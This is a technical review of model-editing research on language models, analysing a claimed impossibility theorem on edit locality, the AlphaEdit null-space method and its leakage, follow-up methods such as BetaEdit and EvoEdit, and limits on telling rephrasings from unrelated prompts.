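Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, presents sixteen impossibility results about AI systems, each with a design rule. The eighth concerns editing. Its setting is the linear associative memory, with *n* keys of length 1 in *d* dimensions and a superposition ratio α = *n*/*d* greater than 1. The theorem assumes that the keys are nearly orthogonal:

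$$|k_i^{\top}k_j|\le\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\ \text{ for } i\ne j,\qquad \sum_{j\neq i}(k_i^{\top}k_j)^2\le c^2\alpha .$$

It then states that any change Δ that moves the value of fact *i* by exactly δ disturbs the other facts by at least a certain amount on average:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}|\Delta k_j|\ \ge\ \frac{c}{\sqrt d}\,|\delta|\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right).$$

Guo calls the exact change to fact *i* "perfect generalisation" and describes the result as a conflict between locality and generalisation. But this condition involves only one key, so it is a strict form of edit success, and the theorem doesn't cover rephrased prompts.

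The proof has five steps.

1. The smallest change that makes the edit is Δ = δ*k*ᵢᵀ. It moves the value of fact *j* by δ times the inner product of *k*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ, which has a typical size of *c*|δ|/√*d*.
2. To cancel this interference, an editor can add a correction that has no effect on *k*ᵢ. Each row of the correction then has *d* − 1 degrees of freedom, but perfect locality imposes *n* − 1 conditions on it.
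3. If *n* is greater than *d*, there are more conditions than degrees of freedom. Guo infers that the best correction leaves *n* − *d* facts with the interference of step 1. These are a fraction of about 1 − 1/α of all the facts, and multiplying the two gives the bound.
4. The bound is positive whenever α is greater than 1, so perfect locality is impossible. At α = 1 or below it becomes possible.
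5. Adding up the interference from *K* edits of average size η, and setting the total equal to a tolerance τ, gives a budget:

$$K^{*}=\frac{\tau\sqrt d}{c\,\eta\,(1-1/\alpha)} .$$

For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses *d* = 4,096, α = 2.1, *c* = 1.10, η = 0.87 and τ = 0.1, which gives 12.8 edits.

### Why the theorem fails for some keys

The assumption sets an upper bound on the overlaps between keys, so if it holds for *c* = 1.1, it also holds for *c* = 11. But the damage the theorem guarantees is proportional to *c*, so weakening the assumption tenfold would guarantee ten times as much damage, which can't be right. Proving that damage is unavoidable requires a lower bound on the overlaps, which the assumption doesn't provide. Step 1 introduces one by treating the inner products as random numbers with variance 1/*d*.

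Without that extra assumption, the theorem is false. A counterexample in three dimensions has the four keys (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1), so α is 4/3 and the stated assumption holds with *c* = 1.25. According to the theorem, an edit to the last key must move the other values by at least 0.18|δ| on average. But the last key is orthogonal to the others, so the change Δ = δ(0, 0, 1) makes the edit without moving any of their values.

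The same thing can happen at a realistic size. Suppose the keys in 4,096 dimensions are the coordinate axes and the columns of a Hadamard matrix, a square array of plus and minus ones with orthogonal columns, scaled to length 1. No two of these 8,192 keys have an inner product larger than 1/64. If we add one more dimension and one more key along it, the assumption holds with *c* = 1.1 and α is about 2, close to the values for Llama-2 7B, but the extra key can still be edited perfectly.

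The argument fails because a system with more conditions than unknowns may still have a solution. Whether it does depends on whether the edited key lies in the span of the other keys. Shi and colleagues review feature capacity, which is 1 for a feature orthogonal to all the others and smaller for one that shares its direction with others. Superposition forces the capacity of some features, but not all, below 1.

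### What holds on average

A classical result, the Welch bound, supplies a floor of the kind that the proof needs. For *n* vectors of length 1 in *d* dimensions, the average squared inner product over all pairs of different vectors is at least

$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)} .$$

To see why, we can put all the inner products in an *n* × *n* table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to *n*. At most *d* of them are nonzero, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least *n*²/*d*. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries, so the squared entries also add up to at least *n*²/*d*. Subtracting the *n* ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives the bound.

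With Guo's values for Llama-2 7B, the root-mean-square overlap must be at least 0.011. But the Welch bound applies to an average over pairs, so a particular key could still have no overlap at all. The bound also concerns only the overlaps, which determine the interference of the simple update in step 1, and an editor can choose a better update.

The least-squares theorem for a single layer closes this second gap. Let *C* now be the sum over all *n* keys, including the edited one, and let

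$$h_i=k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i .$$

This number lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 exactly when *k*ᵢ lies outside the span of the other keys. The smallest total squared damage that a full edit to fact *i* can do is |δ|²(1/*h*ᵢ − 1), which is the earlier bound in a different notation. Since the *h*ᵢ average *d*/*n*, the average of 1/*h*ᵢ is at least *n*/*d* = α. Therefore

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\min}(i)\ \ge\ (\alpha-1)\,|\delta|^2 .$$

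This result holds for every linear update and every arrangement of keys that spans the space, without assuming the keys are nearly orthogonal. It is a true version of what the thesis set out to prove, but it averages over the choice of fact to edit, so some facts may be harmless to edit if editing others does correspondingly more harm.

For random keys, all the *h*ᵢ are close to *d*/*n*, and nearly every edit does close to the average damage. The least total is then about (α − 1)|δ|². Shared among the other facts, it comes to

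$$\frac{1}{d}\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)|\delta|^2$$

per fact. With α = 2.1 and *d* = 4,096, each fact moves by about 1.1% of the size of the edit.

Step 3 of the proof reaches a similar size through an invalid argument. It assumes that the best correction fully protects most of the *d* dimensions' worth of facts and leaves the rest with the small interference of step 1. The least-squares update instead spreads the damage over all the facts. An editor could choose *d* − 1 facts and spare them entirely, but the edited key typically lies so close to their span that the update must be very large, and each remaining fact then moves by roughly as much as the edited one. For random keys, the average interference of the least-squares update is still 0.58|δ|/√*d* at α = 2.1, the same as the theorem's figure with *c* = 1.10. The thesis therefore gives about the right size for the damage from one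 edit when keys are random, but it wrongly presents that size as a minimum for every key.

Real keys are not random, though. In the last layers of two Llama 3 models, Hu and colleagues found that keys were mostly near right angles after whitening but not before. The thesis's assumption applies to keys before whitening and limits their cosine similarity to 0.017 for Llama-2 7B. But in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar width, the typical similarity between different subjects' keys was 0.04. The interference coefficients also have a heavy tail, so a few related facts may move by most of δ while thousands of others barely move.

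A 1% shift in a value need not change any answer. According to Shi and colleagues, a nonlinear decoder in toy models can suppress interference between features that are rarely active together, since the interference is then rare and small. A network that stores more features than dimensions already depends on something of this kind, because it could hardly store facts in superposition if overlaps of this size spoiled its answers. The case for a practical limit therefore depends on how the damage from many edits adds up.

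### From one edit to thirteen

The budget adds the interference of successive edits as if every edit pushed each stored value in the same direction. But step 5 assumes independent edits, whose pushes would partly cancel, so the total would grow with the square root of the number of edits. If each edit contributes τ/12.8, it takes 12.8² edits, or about 163, to reach the tolerance. Guo's variance formula in step 5 gives about 85 because it treats the factor 1 − 1/α differently. In both cases the budget grows in proportion to *d* rather than √*d*.

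Hu and colleagues likewise write that the interference accumulates linearly. Their measurements are evidence against this for unrelated edits, since the coefficients average about zero. Linear growth is more plausible for edits that have something in common, such as all inserting the answer "French".

Adding sizes without any cancellation assumes the worst case. If the damage per edit were known, the sum would show how many edits are guaranteed to stay within the tolerance, but it couldn't show when further edits must exceed it. Markov's inequality, which the proof also cites, has the same limitation because it can only show that a quantity with a small average is unlikely to be large.

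Several of the inputs are also questionable. The thesis takes its value of *c* for Llama-2 7B from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which analyses a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A superposition ratio of 2.1 implies only about 8,600 features, fewer than half the number of facts in CounterFact. This low count has a limited effect on the budget, because even an unlimited number of features would only lower it from 12.8 to 6.7.

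The choice of *d* matters more. In Llama-2 7B, 4,096 is the width of the vector passed between layers, but the keys that ROME edits belong to the hidden part of the feed-forward layer, which has 11,008 dimensions. If there were only 8,600 features, α would be 0.78 for these keys, and the theorem would set no limit.

The tolerance τ is the least certain input, because it has no independent meaning. Guo set it at the level where the model's retention of general-knowledge facts began to fall measurably. Values of τ between 0.05 and 0.15 give budgets between 6 and 19 edits.

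### The experiments

The thesis tests the budget by making up to 50 edits to Llama-2 7B and checking 5,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The table gives the averages over five runs.

| Edits | ROME: edit success | ROME: facts retained | MEMIT: edit success | MEMIT: facts retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 96.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
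| 10 | 94.3% | 90.8% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 90.7% | 84.1% | 92.8% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 84.9% | 74.3% | 89.2% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 76.2% | 58.1% | 84.1% | 72.9% |

These losses are serious. After 50 ROME edits, the model had lost about two fifths of the facts. But retention falls steadily, with no sudden drop at thirteen edits. ROME loses roughly one percentage point of retention per edit throughout the table, and MEMIT a little over half a point. The thesis describes the budget as a hard ceiling, but its position depends on the chosen retention threshold. With a threshold of 80% instead of 90%, the same data would give ROME about 19 edits.

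The steady decline in retention scores is some evidence for linear accumulation, but it would also appear if each edit ruined a separate 1% of the facts, with no accumulation in any single fact.

Guo reports that ROME's retention falls below 90% at about 15 edits, close to the predicted 13, but interpolating from the thesis's table gives 10.6. For MEMIT, which edited three layers, the thesis multiplies the budget by three and predicts 38 edits. Guo reports 25, and the table gives 15.6. The reported 15 and 25 fit the table's edit success columns much better than its retention columns, so Guo may have mixed them up. With either figure for MEMIT, multiplying the budget by the number of layers greatly overestimates how many edits it can make before retention falls below 90%.

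The comparison across models is the strongest evidence in the thesis.

| Model | Predicted budget | Observed budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4.7 | 5 ± 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 6.2 | 6 ± 1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 9.1 | 9 ± 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.4 | 12 ± 1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 12.8 | 13 ± 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.6 | 14 ± 2 |

The agreement for Llama-2 7B is partly circular, because the tolerance was chosen using retention on the same benchmark. The budget's growth with model size is more informative. From GPT-2 Small to Llama-2 7B, *d* increases by a factor of 5.3, √*d* by 2.3 and the observed budget by 2.6. This is much closer to the square-root growth the thesis predicts than to the growth that independent edits would produce, so ROME's successive edits may not behave like independent ones. However, the models also differ in depth and training data, and results from six models edited with one algorithm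 can't show that every algorithm would follow the same curve.

Guo also tried updates of higher rank, which change the matrix in several directions at once. The budget rose from 13 edits at rank 1 to 34 at rank 3, 51 at rank 5 and 89 at rank 10. If the budget grew in proportion to rank, it would be 130 at rank 10. The thesis attributes the shortfall of 41 edits to a correction of order *r*²/*d*, where *r* is the rank. But *r*²/*d* is only 0.02 at rank 10, so the correction would need a very large constant factor to explain the shortfall.

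### How far the budget applies

Guo calls the budget a design guideline and notes that it describes expected damage, so a particular series of edits may exceed it harmlessly or fail sooner. The theorem assumes that features combine linearly, but real networks also combine them nonlinearly, and Guo lists the nonlinear case as an open problem. Models trained to keep their features separate might allow more local edits. These caveats are reasonable but hard to reconcile with Guo's advice to retrain at the fourteenth edit and statement that no engineering trick can avoid this.

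Other researchers have made far more than thirteen edits. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, made 10,000 sequential edits to models including Llama-2 7B without loss of general ability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, also made 10,000 edits, and locality on the ZsRE benchmark fell by an average of 1.4%.

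Guo responds that recent methods which exceed the budget don't meet at least one of its conditions. This is fair for NeuralDB, which looks facts up in an external memory. It is less convincing for LyapLock, which the thesis exempts from the budget because it constrains its updates differently. LyapLock uses a least-squares formula to change the same kind of weight matrix, and the theorem is supposed to cover every such change, whichever algorithm produces it. LyapLock's results suggest that thirteen edits is roughly where ROME reaches a chosen threshold on one model, and that a better algorithm can make many more edits before reaching it.

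## Null-space editing: a guarantee of no damage and why it leaks

According to Guo's theorem, every change to a crowded weight matrix disturbs other facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) prove in *AlphaEdit* that their edits to the same kind of matrix leave preserved facts exactly as they were. Their proof is correct, but it assumes that the preserved keys leave some directions of the key space unused. In real layers, the preserved keys apparently use every direction, though some only slightly.

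### How AlphaEdit works

MEMIT minimizes the sum of the errors on old and new facts, so it has to trade one off against the other. AlphaEdit drops the error on old facts from the sum and instead restricts the directions in which the update can act.

1. Collect the keys of facts to preserve, as the columns of a matrix *K*₀. Fang and colleagues describe a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, which stands in for everything the model knows.
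2. Compute *C* = *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ and its eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue is the total squared size of the preserved keys along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that no preserved key uses.
3. Keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a cut-off. With these as the columns of *U*, the projector *P* = *UU*ᵀ removes everything from a vector except its part in the kept directions.
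4. Among updates that act only in the kept directions, find the one that best writes the new values, with a penalty on its size and on changes to the values of earlier edits.

Let *K*₁ hold the edited keys, *R* the required changes in value, and *K*ₚ the keys of earlier edits. The update is then

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}P\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I\big)^{-1}.$$

If every kept eigenvalue is exactly zero, then *PK*₀ = 0. An update that acts only in the kept directions satisfies Δ = Δ*P*, so

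$$(W+\Delta)K_0=WK_0+\Delta PK_0=WK_0 .$$

The preserved values stay the same no matter how large the update is or how many such updates follow. The span condition for a perfect edit still applies, because AlphaEdit can write a fact only through the part of its key outside the span of the preserved keys.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3 8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the edits and 94.2% of rephrasings, against 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. Scores on six broad language tasks held steady through 3,000 edits. But locality, which is measured on neighbouring facts, fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, compared with 51.6% for MEMIT. It would not have fallen if the model had kept all its old values. Either the neighbouring facts had keys that the sample didn't cover, or the projector let part of the update through.

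### The cut-off

*AlphaEdit* notes in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so the method treats those below 0.01 as zero. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that *C* typically has full rank, meaning that the sampled keys span the whole space. No eigenvalue is then zero, and a cut-off of exactly zero would rule out every edit. AlphaEdit therefore keeps directions in which the sampled keys are small but not absent.

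A cut-off τ still gives a weaker guarantee. The total squared damage to the sampled keys is at most τ times the squared norm of the update:

$$D(\Delta)\le\tau\,\|\Delta\|^2 .$$

Lowering τ tightens this bound for an update of a given size, but it also removes directions from *P*, so less of the edited key *k*ₑ remains. A full edit then needs a norm of at least |δ|/|*Pk*ₑ|, which grows as *Pk*ₑ shrinks. AlphaEdit's penalty on size stops it from making such a large update. For a single edit, it writes only the fraction

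$$s=\frac{|Pk_e|^2}{1+|Pk_e|^2}.$$

Suppose three directions have eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, and the edited key has components 0.8, 0.592 and 0.1 along them. The value is a single number, which the edit should raise by 1.

| Directions the update may use | Fraction AlphaEdit writes | Norm of a full edit | Squared damage of a full edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one with eigenvalue 0.01 | 1% | 10 | 1.00 |
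| Those with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 | 26% | 1.7 | 2.70 |
| All three, by ROME's least-squares formula | – | 7.4 | 0.74 |

In the first row the cut-off is so tight that AlphaEdit hardly writes the edit at all. In the second it writes more, but a full edit would do almost three times the damage. The last row is the theorem's minimum for a single layer, so no cut-off can beat it on the sampled keys. Projection can still help on inputs outside the sample, which this sum doesn't include. The update in the second row is less than a quarter of the size of the least-squares one, which limits its effect on those inputs.

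### How much AlphaEdit leaks

Liu and colleagues define knowledge leakage as the size of the change in the preserved values:

$$L=\|(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|,\qquad V_0=WK_0 .$$

This is the square root of the total squared damage *D*. They tracked it on Llama-3 8B over 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits, and found that AlphaEdit's leakage grew throughout and was often higher than MEMIT's. The least-squares theorem makes this unsurprising, even though only AlphaEdit comes with a guarantee. MEMIT's formula penalizes damage to the sampled keys, whereas AlphaEdit treats changes along all the kept directions as equally harmless.

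Their remedy, BetaEdit, puts the penalty for changing old values back into the projected problem:

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}P\big(\lambda_2I+(K_1K_1^{\top}+\lambda_1K_0K_0^{\top})P\big)^{-1}.$$

In the second row of the example, this penalty could reduce the damage of a full edit from 2.70 to 0.74, because the update would shift towards the direction with the smaller eigenvalue. BetaEdit also adds the keys of past edits to the protected set and recomputes *P* every 1,000 edits.

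If *P* is the identity matrix and λ₂ is zero, the formula is the same as MEMIT's except for the terms for earlier edits. BetaEdit therefore restores the trade-off that AlphaEdit was meant to remove, and λ₁ controls it. In a test with 5,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, setting λ₁ to 0 or 10 ruined the model, while setting it to 10,000 gave high locality but fewer successful edits.

Liu and colleagues then compared the methods on long sequences of edits, made one at a time. Every method in the table below also protected its earlier edits. They counted an answer as right only if it was the model's top choice, which is stricter than CounterFact's usual comparison of two answers. By this standard, the unedited Llama-3 8B was right on about 22% of the neighbouring prompts.

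| Method | Success, 5,000 edits | Locality, 5,000 edits | Success, 10,000 edits | Locality, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.1% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit | 89.0% | 15.1% | 73.2% | 10.2% |

This model's collapse under AlphaEdit was therefore avoidable, since it survived the same edits under BetaEdit, which uses a different formula for the same matrices. But after 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, it answered fewer than half as many neighbouring prompts correctly as before, although it still scored 57.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

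On Llama-3 8B, removing either of BetaEdit's additions reduced success to zero after 5,000 edits. On the older GPT-J, the additions made little difference. Plain AlphaEdit succeeded on 95.9% of 5,000 edits and 82.6% of 10,000, compared with 96.6% and 86.0% for BetaEdit. Leakage evidently does more harm in some models than in others, which the rank of *C* alone doesn't explain.

### Repeating AlphaEdit's experiments

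In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) ran the released code on the three original models and closely matched the published scores for edit success, generalisation and locality after 2,000 edits. They then continued to 10,000 edits and added a smaller Llama model. Each cell below gives edit success, then locality.

| Model | Locality before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
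|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 89.5% | 99.3% / 69.0% | 49.0% / 49.5% | 69.4% / 52.9% |
| GPT-J | 83.4% | 99.8% / 75.7% | 48.3% / 51.4% | 97.8% / 62.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 78.1% | 99.5% / 66.1% | 49.2% / 51.3% | 48.5% / 51.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 87.1% | 97.5% / 66.5% | 48.2% / 46.7% | 47.5% / 44.9% |

These scores are based on which of two answers is more probable, so random guessing would score 50%. All four models scored close to 50% after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may be full by then.

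GPT-J's recovery makes this explanation hard to believe for that model. If the first 5,000 edits had ruined the model, 5,000 more shouldn't have restored them. Liu and colleagues also measured 95.9% success for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after 5,000 edits, under their stricter scoring. A fault in the 5,000-edit run seems more likely than a full null space. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

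The figures for Llama-3 8B after 10,000 edits are more reliable, because Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found almost the same for AlphaEdit on that model in *EvoEdit*, with 66.8% success and 51.8% locality. Suresh and Hariharan report that general ability also suffered, with the model's MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 over the 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

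AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, but these failures provide little evidence about the guarantee. Phi-3 answered only about 2% of the ZsRE questions correctly even before editing, which suggests a problem with the test setup. For Gemma-2, Suresh and Hariharan blame a normalisation step after the feed-forward layer. This step might stop an edit from taking effect, but it can't break the preservation proof, because if the edited matrix returns the same values as before, every later step receives the same input.

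Suresh and Hariharan's main caveat is that the code that generates text appears to mishandle batches of prompts with different lengths. The scores for fluency and for consistency with reference texts came out well below the published ones. Replacing this code brought the unedited models' consistency scores closer to the published figures, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't establish whether another bug or the editing itself was responsible. Edit success and locality scores don't depend on this code because they compare the probabilities of given answers, so they could also be high in a model that no longer writes sensibly.

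### Using up the kept directions

AlphaEdit uses the same projector for every edit and only penalises changes to earlier ones. EvoEdit instead removes the directions that each batch of edited keys occupies:

$$P_t=P_{t-1}-QQ^{\top},$$

where the columns of *Q* are an orthonormal basis for the part of the batch's keys that lies in the directions still available. Later edits can then disturb earlier ones only through very small components that the method discards for numerical stability.

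EvoEdit protects earlier edits well. Lyu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B one at a time, then retested the first 100. The success rate on those 100 had fallen by 53 percentage points with AlphaEdit and by 2 with EvoEdit. After 10,000 edits in batches of 100, EvoEdit's success rate was 98.3% and its locality 63.9%, both far above AlphaEdit's. The edited model still did much worse on neighbouring facts than the unedited model.

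The formula also implies a limit on capacity. Without the discarding step, every edited key that is linearly independent of the others uses up one direction. If the initial cut-off keeps *r* directions, the projector reaches zero after *r* such edits and no more are possible. A key in Llama-3 8B has 14,336 dimensions, so *r* can't exceed that. Ten thousand independent keys would take up more than two thirds of the space. EvoEdit's success at that scale means that the cut-off kept most of the space, the edited keys overlapped heavily, or the discarding step saved many directions. Counting the remaining directions after each batch would distinguish these cases and show how close the method was to its limit.

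### A bad estimate or no null space

Sampling error can't explain the leak, because Liu and colleagues define leakage on *K*₀, the same keys that determine the projector. A projector built from a bad estimate would still protect those keys and fail only on others, but if there is no null space, it must fail on the sampled keys too. A larger sample wouldn't help, because adding keys can only enlarge their span.

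Faulty projection doesn't explain the leak either. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) measured how much of the update lay outside the kept directions after 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL. The share was about 0.0003% for AlphaEdit, which is the limit of numerical precision, and 26.6% for MEMIT. Yet the two methods preserved neighbouring facts equally well, with a locality of 64.4% for both. AlphaEdit did have a higher edit success rate, at 97.1% against 90.8%.

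A bad estimate can still add to the damage. When Fang and colleagues cut the sample to a tenth, locality on Llama-3 8B fell from 67.9% to 56.1%, while edit success fell only from 98.9% to 95.2%. If each fact supplies one key, as they describe, the smaller sample has 10,000 keys in 14,336 dimensions, so at least 4,336 eigenvalues are exactly zero. The sample therefore has a true null space, yet locality was worse. The comparison isn't clean, because if *C* is a plain sum over keys, as in the formula, a smaller sample also lowers the eigenvalues, and a fixed cut-off admits more directions to the null space.

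Random matrix theory gives a rough idea of how large the estimation error can be. If keys were Gaussian, the average squared leakage on new keys from the same source would be at most about 2.6 times the average on a sample of 100,000 keys. With the 44 million keys that Gupta and colleagues report for MEMIT's standard recipe, the limit would be about 1.04 times. Real keys are not Gaussian, and neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so the true factors may be larger. Neither figure applies to text unlike Wikipedia, such as computer code.

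A direct test would split the sampled keys in half, build the projector from one half, and measure leakage per key on both. More data from the same source will help if leakage is much higher on the unused half, but not if the two figures are about equal. The test should fix the number of kept directions, not the cut-off, to avoid the problem with the smaller sample. *SUIT* (2025) reports a related check on a different editor. Key directions estimated from 10,000 entities had an average correlation of 0.81 with those estimated from the full 25,799, and the editing scores were nearly identical. But these were the directions in which keys are large, and AlphaEdit depends on those in which they are small.

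The eigenvalues would also be informative. If they drop sharply to almost zero, the layer has an approximate null space, and the drop is a natural place for the cut-off. If they decline smoothly, every cut-off is a compromise between limiting damage and leaving room to edit.

*LOKI* (2026) avoids sampling by using the null space of the model's weights. However, the keys may still have components along directions that the weights map to zero, so AlphaEdit's one-line proof doesn't apply.

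None of these measurements shows how many answers change, so the split-sample test should also record the model's answers on prompts from the unused half. If those answers stay the same while leakage grows, a harmless edit of the model's behaviour is still possible, even though the missing null space rules out a perfect edit of the layer's values.

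## Telling rephrasings from unrelated prompts

A null-space projector protects a list of sampled keys. Generalisation can't rely on a list, because users phrase questions in ways that nobody has sampled. After the prime minister edit, the model has to give the new answer to "Who is the UK PM?" but not to "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", though the editor received neither prompt. Some part of the edited system must distinguish the two prompts, even if that part is only a weight matrix that responds more strongly to some keys than to others.

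An editor can therefore make two kinds of error: missing a rephrasing, or raising a false alarm by changing the answer to an unrelated prompt. The miss rate is 1 minus generalisation, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus locality. An editor that acts only on the exact edited prompt misses every rephrasing and raises no false alarms, so its two rates add up to 100%. The rates of an editor that acts at random also add up to 100%. A sum below 100% is evidence that the editor can tell rephrasings from unrelated prompts.

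*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates on CounterFact with Qwen3-8B. GRACE left 99.99% of unrelated answers unchanged, but its generalisation score of 2.29% was no better than the unedited model's 2.30%, so its error sum was about 98%. The error sum was 54% for ROME and 22% for IBKE, an editor that Chen and colleagues trained on examples of edits.

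### What robust and specific edits require of keys

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, argue that a language model's own keys can't support both goals at once. They call an edit robust if the key of every equivalent prompt retrieves the new answer, and specific if no other key does. Both properties depend on the whitened similarity between a key *k* and the edited key:

$$\beta(k)=k^{\top}C^{-1}k_e .$$

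They derive a lower limit on β for rephrasings and an upper limit for unrelated prompts:

$$\beta_{\min}=\frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{\|(w_{\text{new}}-w_{\text{old}})^{\top}W_V\|\,|v_*|},\qquad
\beta_{\max}=\frac{\epsilon_3}{\max_w|w-w_{\text{new}}|\,\|W_V\|\,|v_*|}.$$

Here ε₁ is the old answer's lead before the edit, ε₂ is the new answer's intended lead after the edit, and ε₃ is the lead of an unrelated fact's own answer over the new one. The vectors *w* turn the model's final state into scores for answers, *v*∗ is the new value, and *W*_V belongs to the single attention layer that connects the edited layer to the output in this simplified model.

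Both limits shrink in proportion as *v*∗ grows. A larger value therefore reaches more distant rephrasings, but it also requires unrelated keys to be less similar to the edited one. If ε₃ ≤ ε₁ + ε₂, then β_min ≥ β_max, whatever the size of the value.

These limits don't prove that robustness and specificity conflict. Within the model, a rephrasing with β below the lower limit must fail, but an unrelated prompt with β above the upper limit may keep its answer, because the upper limit assumes the leaked change points in the most harmful direction. The derivation also omits the denominator *q* from ROME's formula.

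The interference coefficient *p*, which equals β(*k*)/*q*, gives a simpler condition. Suppose the full edit raises the new answer by 8 points relative to its rivals, and the scores change linearly. A prompt then switches to the new answer if *p* is greater than its current answer's lead divided by 8. This threshold is 0.25 for a lead of 2 points and 0.75 for a lead of 6. The edit must exceed the threshold on rephrasings but stay below it on unrelated prompts. These goals conflict when an unrelated prompt's key is about as similar to the edited prompt's key as a rephrasing's is, and its current answer has only a small lead.

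Yan and colleagues measured key similarities in Llama-2 7B for 100 CounterFact facts. Rephrasing the subject's name, such as from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally reduced the similarity from 1 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. Placing 512 tokens of unrelated text before the prompt reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9. They also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia for unrelated passages with similar keys. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage ending in "Kobe", with a score of 3,899.

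This evidence supports each half of the argument better than it supports the whole. The scores for rephrasings are fractions of the subject's similarity to itself, while those for unrelated passages are raw numbers, so the two can't be compared. The unrelated passages are also the ten worst matches for each subject from a huge collection, whereas the rephrasings are ordinary ones.

Whitening may account for some of the low similarity. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* found that the unwhitened keys of rephrased prompts were very close to those of the original prompts, though it used a different model and different rephrasings. The keys may therefore be more usable than the whitened scores suggest.

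### Moving the keys with REP

Yan and colleagues propose a module called Robust Edit Pathway (REP), which changes a key before it reaches the edited matrix. A small network computes a correction that moves the keys of rephrased subjects towards the edited key, and a gate determines which tokens receive it. The training objective rewards this movement and penalises any shift of the edited key. It has no term for unrelated prompts, so their protection depends on the gate.

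The table shows results on 400 CounterFact facts, edited one at a time. REP didn't see the rephrased names in training. EMMET is closely related to ROME and MEMIT.

| Model and editor | Success on rephrased names, without → with REP | Locality, without → with REP | Error sum, without → with REP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, ROME | 62.6% → 75.5% | 96.1% → 94.6% | 41.3% → 29.9% |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 82.4% → 89.2% | 89.2% → 85.5% | 28.4% → 25.3% |
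| Qwen2 7B, MEMIT | 74.8% → 89.7% | 90.3% → 81.8% | 34.9% → 28.5% |
| Qwen2 7B, EMMET | 70.5% → 89.2% | 92.5% → 76.4% | 37.0% → 34.4% |

The error sum falls in every row, so REP improves recognition. On Llama-2 it reduces locality only slightly. With EMMET on Qwen2, however, a 16-point loss of locality offsets most of the gain on rephrased names, although the paper's introduction reports a loss below 1.6 points.

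REP's largest improvement was 78.5 points, with EMMET on Mistral 7B. This was for subjects whose tokens had been shuffled, such as "ia Sloven", in orders that REP saw in training. On unseen shuffles, the same editor and model gained 42 points. It is debatable whether an edit should apply to such strings, since they no longer name the subject. Yan and colleagues note that they tested only single edits, so it is unclear how well many REP corrections would work together.

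### A limit on every detector

How far recognition can improve depends on what the detector reads. Suppose it reads a vector *x* computed from the prompt, and acts whenever *x* falls in some region *A*. Let *P* be the distribution of *x* over rephrasings and *Q* its distribution over unrelated prompts. Then

$$\text{miss rate}+\text{false-alarm rate}=\big(1-P(A)\big)+Q(A)\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

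The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* assign to any region. *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) therefore cannot exceed it for any *A*, which proves the bound. The best detector acts on every input that is more likely under the distribution of rephrasings than under that of unrelated prompts. A detector that decides at random whether to act on some inputs does no better, because its error sum is an average of the error sums of detectors that each act on a fixed region.

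For example, suppose *x* is a single number with a normal distribution of variance 1 in both groups. If the means are 2 apart, the best threshold is halfway between them. It misses about 16% of rephrasings and wrongly accepts about 16% of unrelated prompts, so the sum of the two error rates is at least about 0.32. If the means are 4 apart, each rate is about 2.3%, and the sum is at least about 0.05.

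The bound doesn't depend on the editing algorithm. For a gated edit, *A* is the set of inputs that open the gate. For a change to a weight matrix, *A* is the set of keys for which the layer's value changes by more than a chosen amount. In the second case, the bound limits where the value changes, but later layers can still make the effect on the answer depend on the rest of the prompt.

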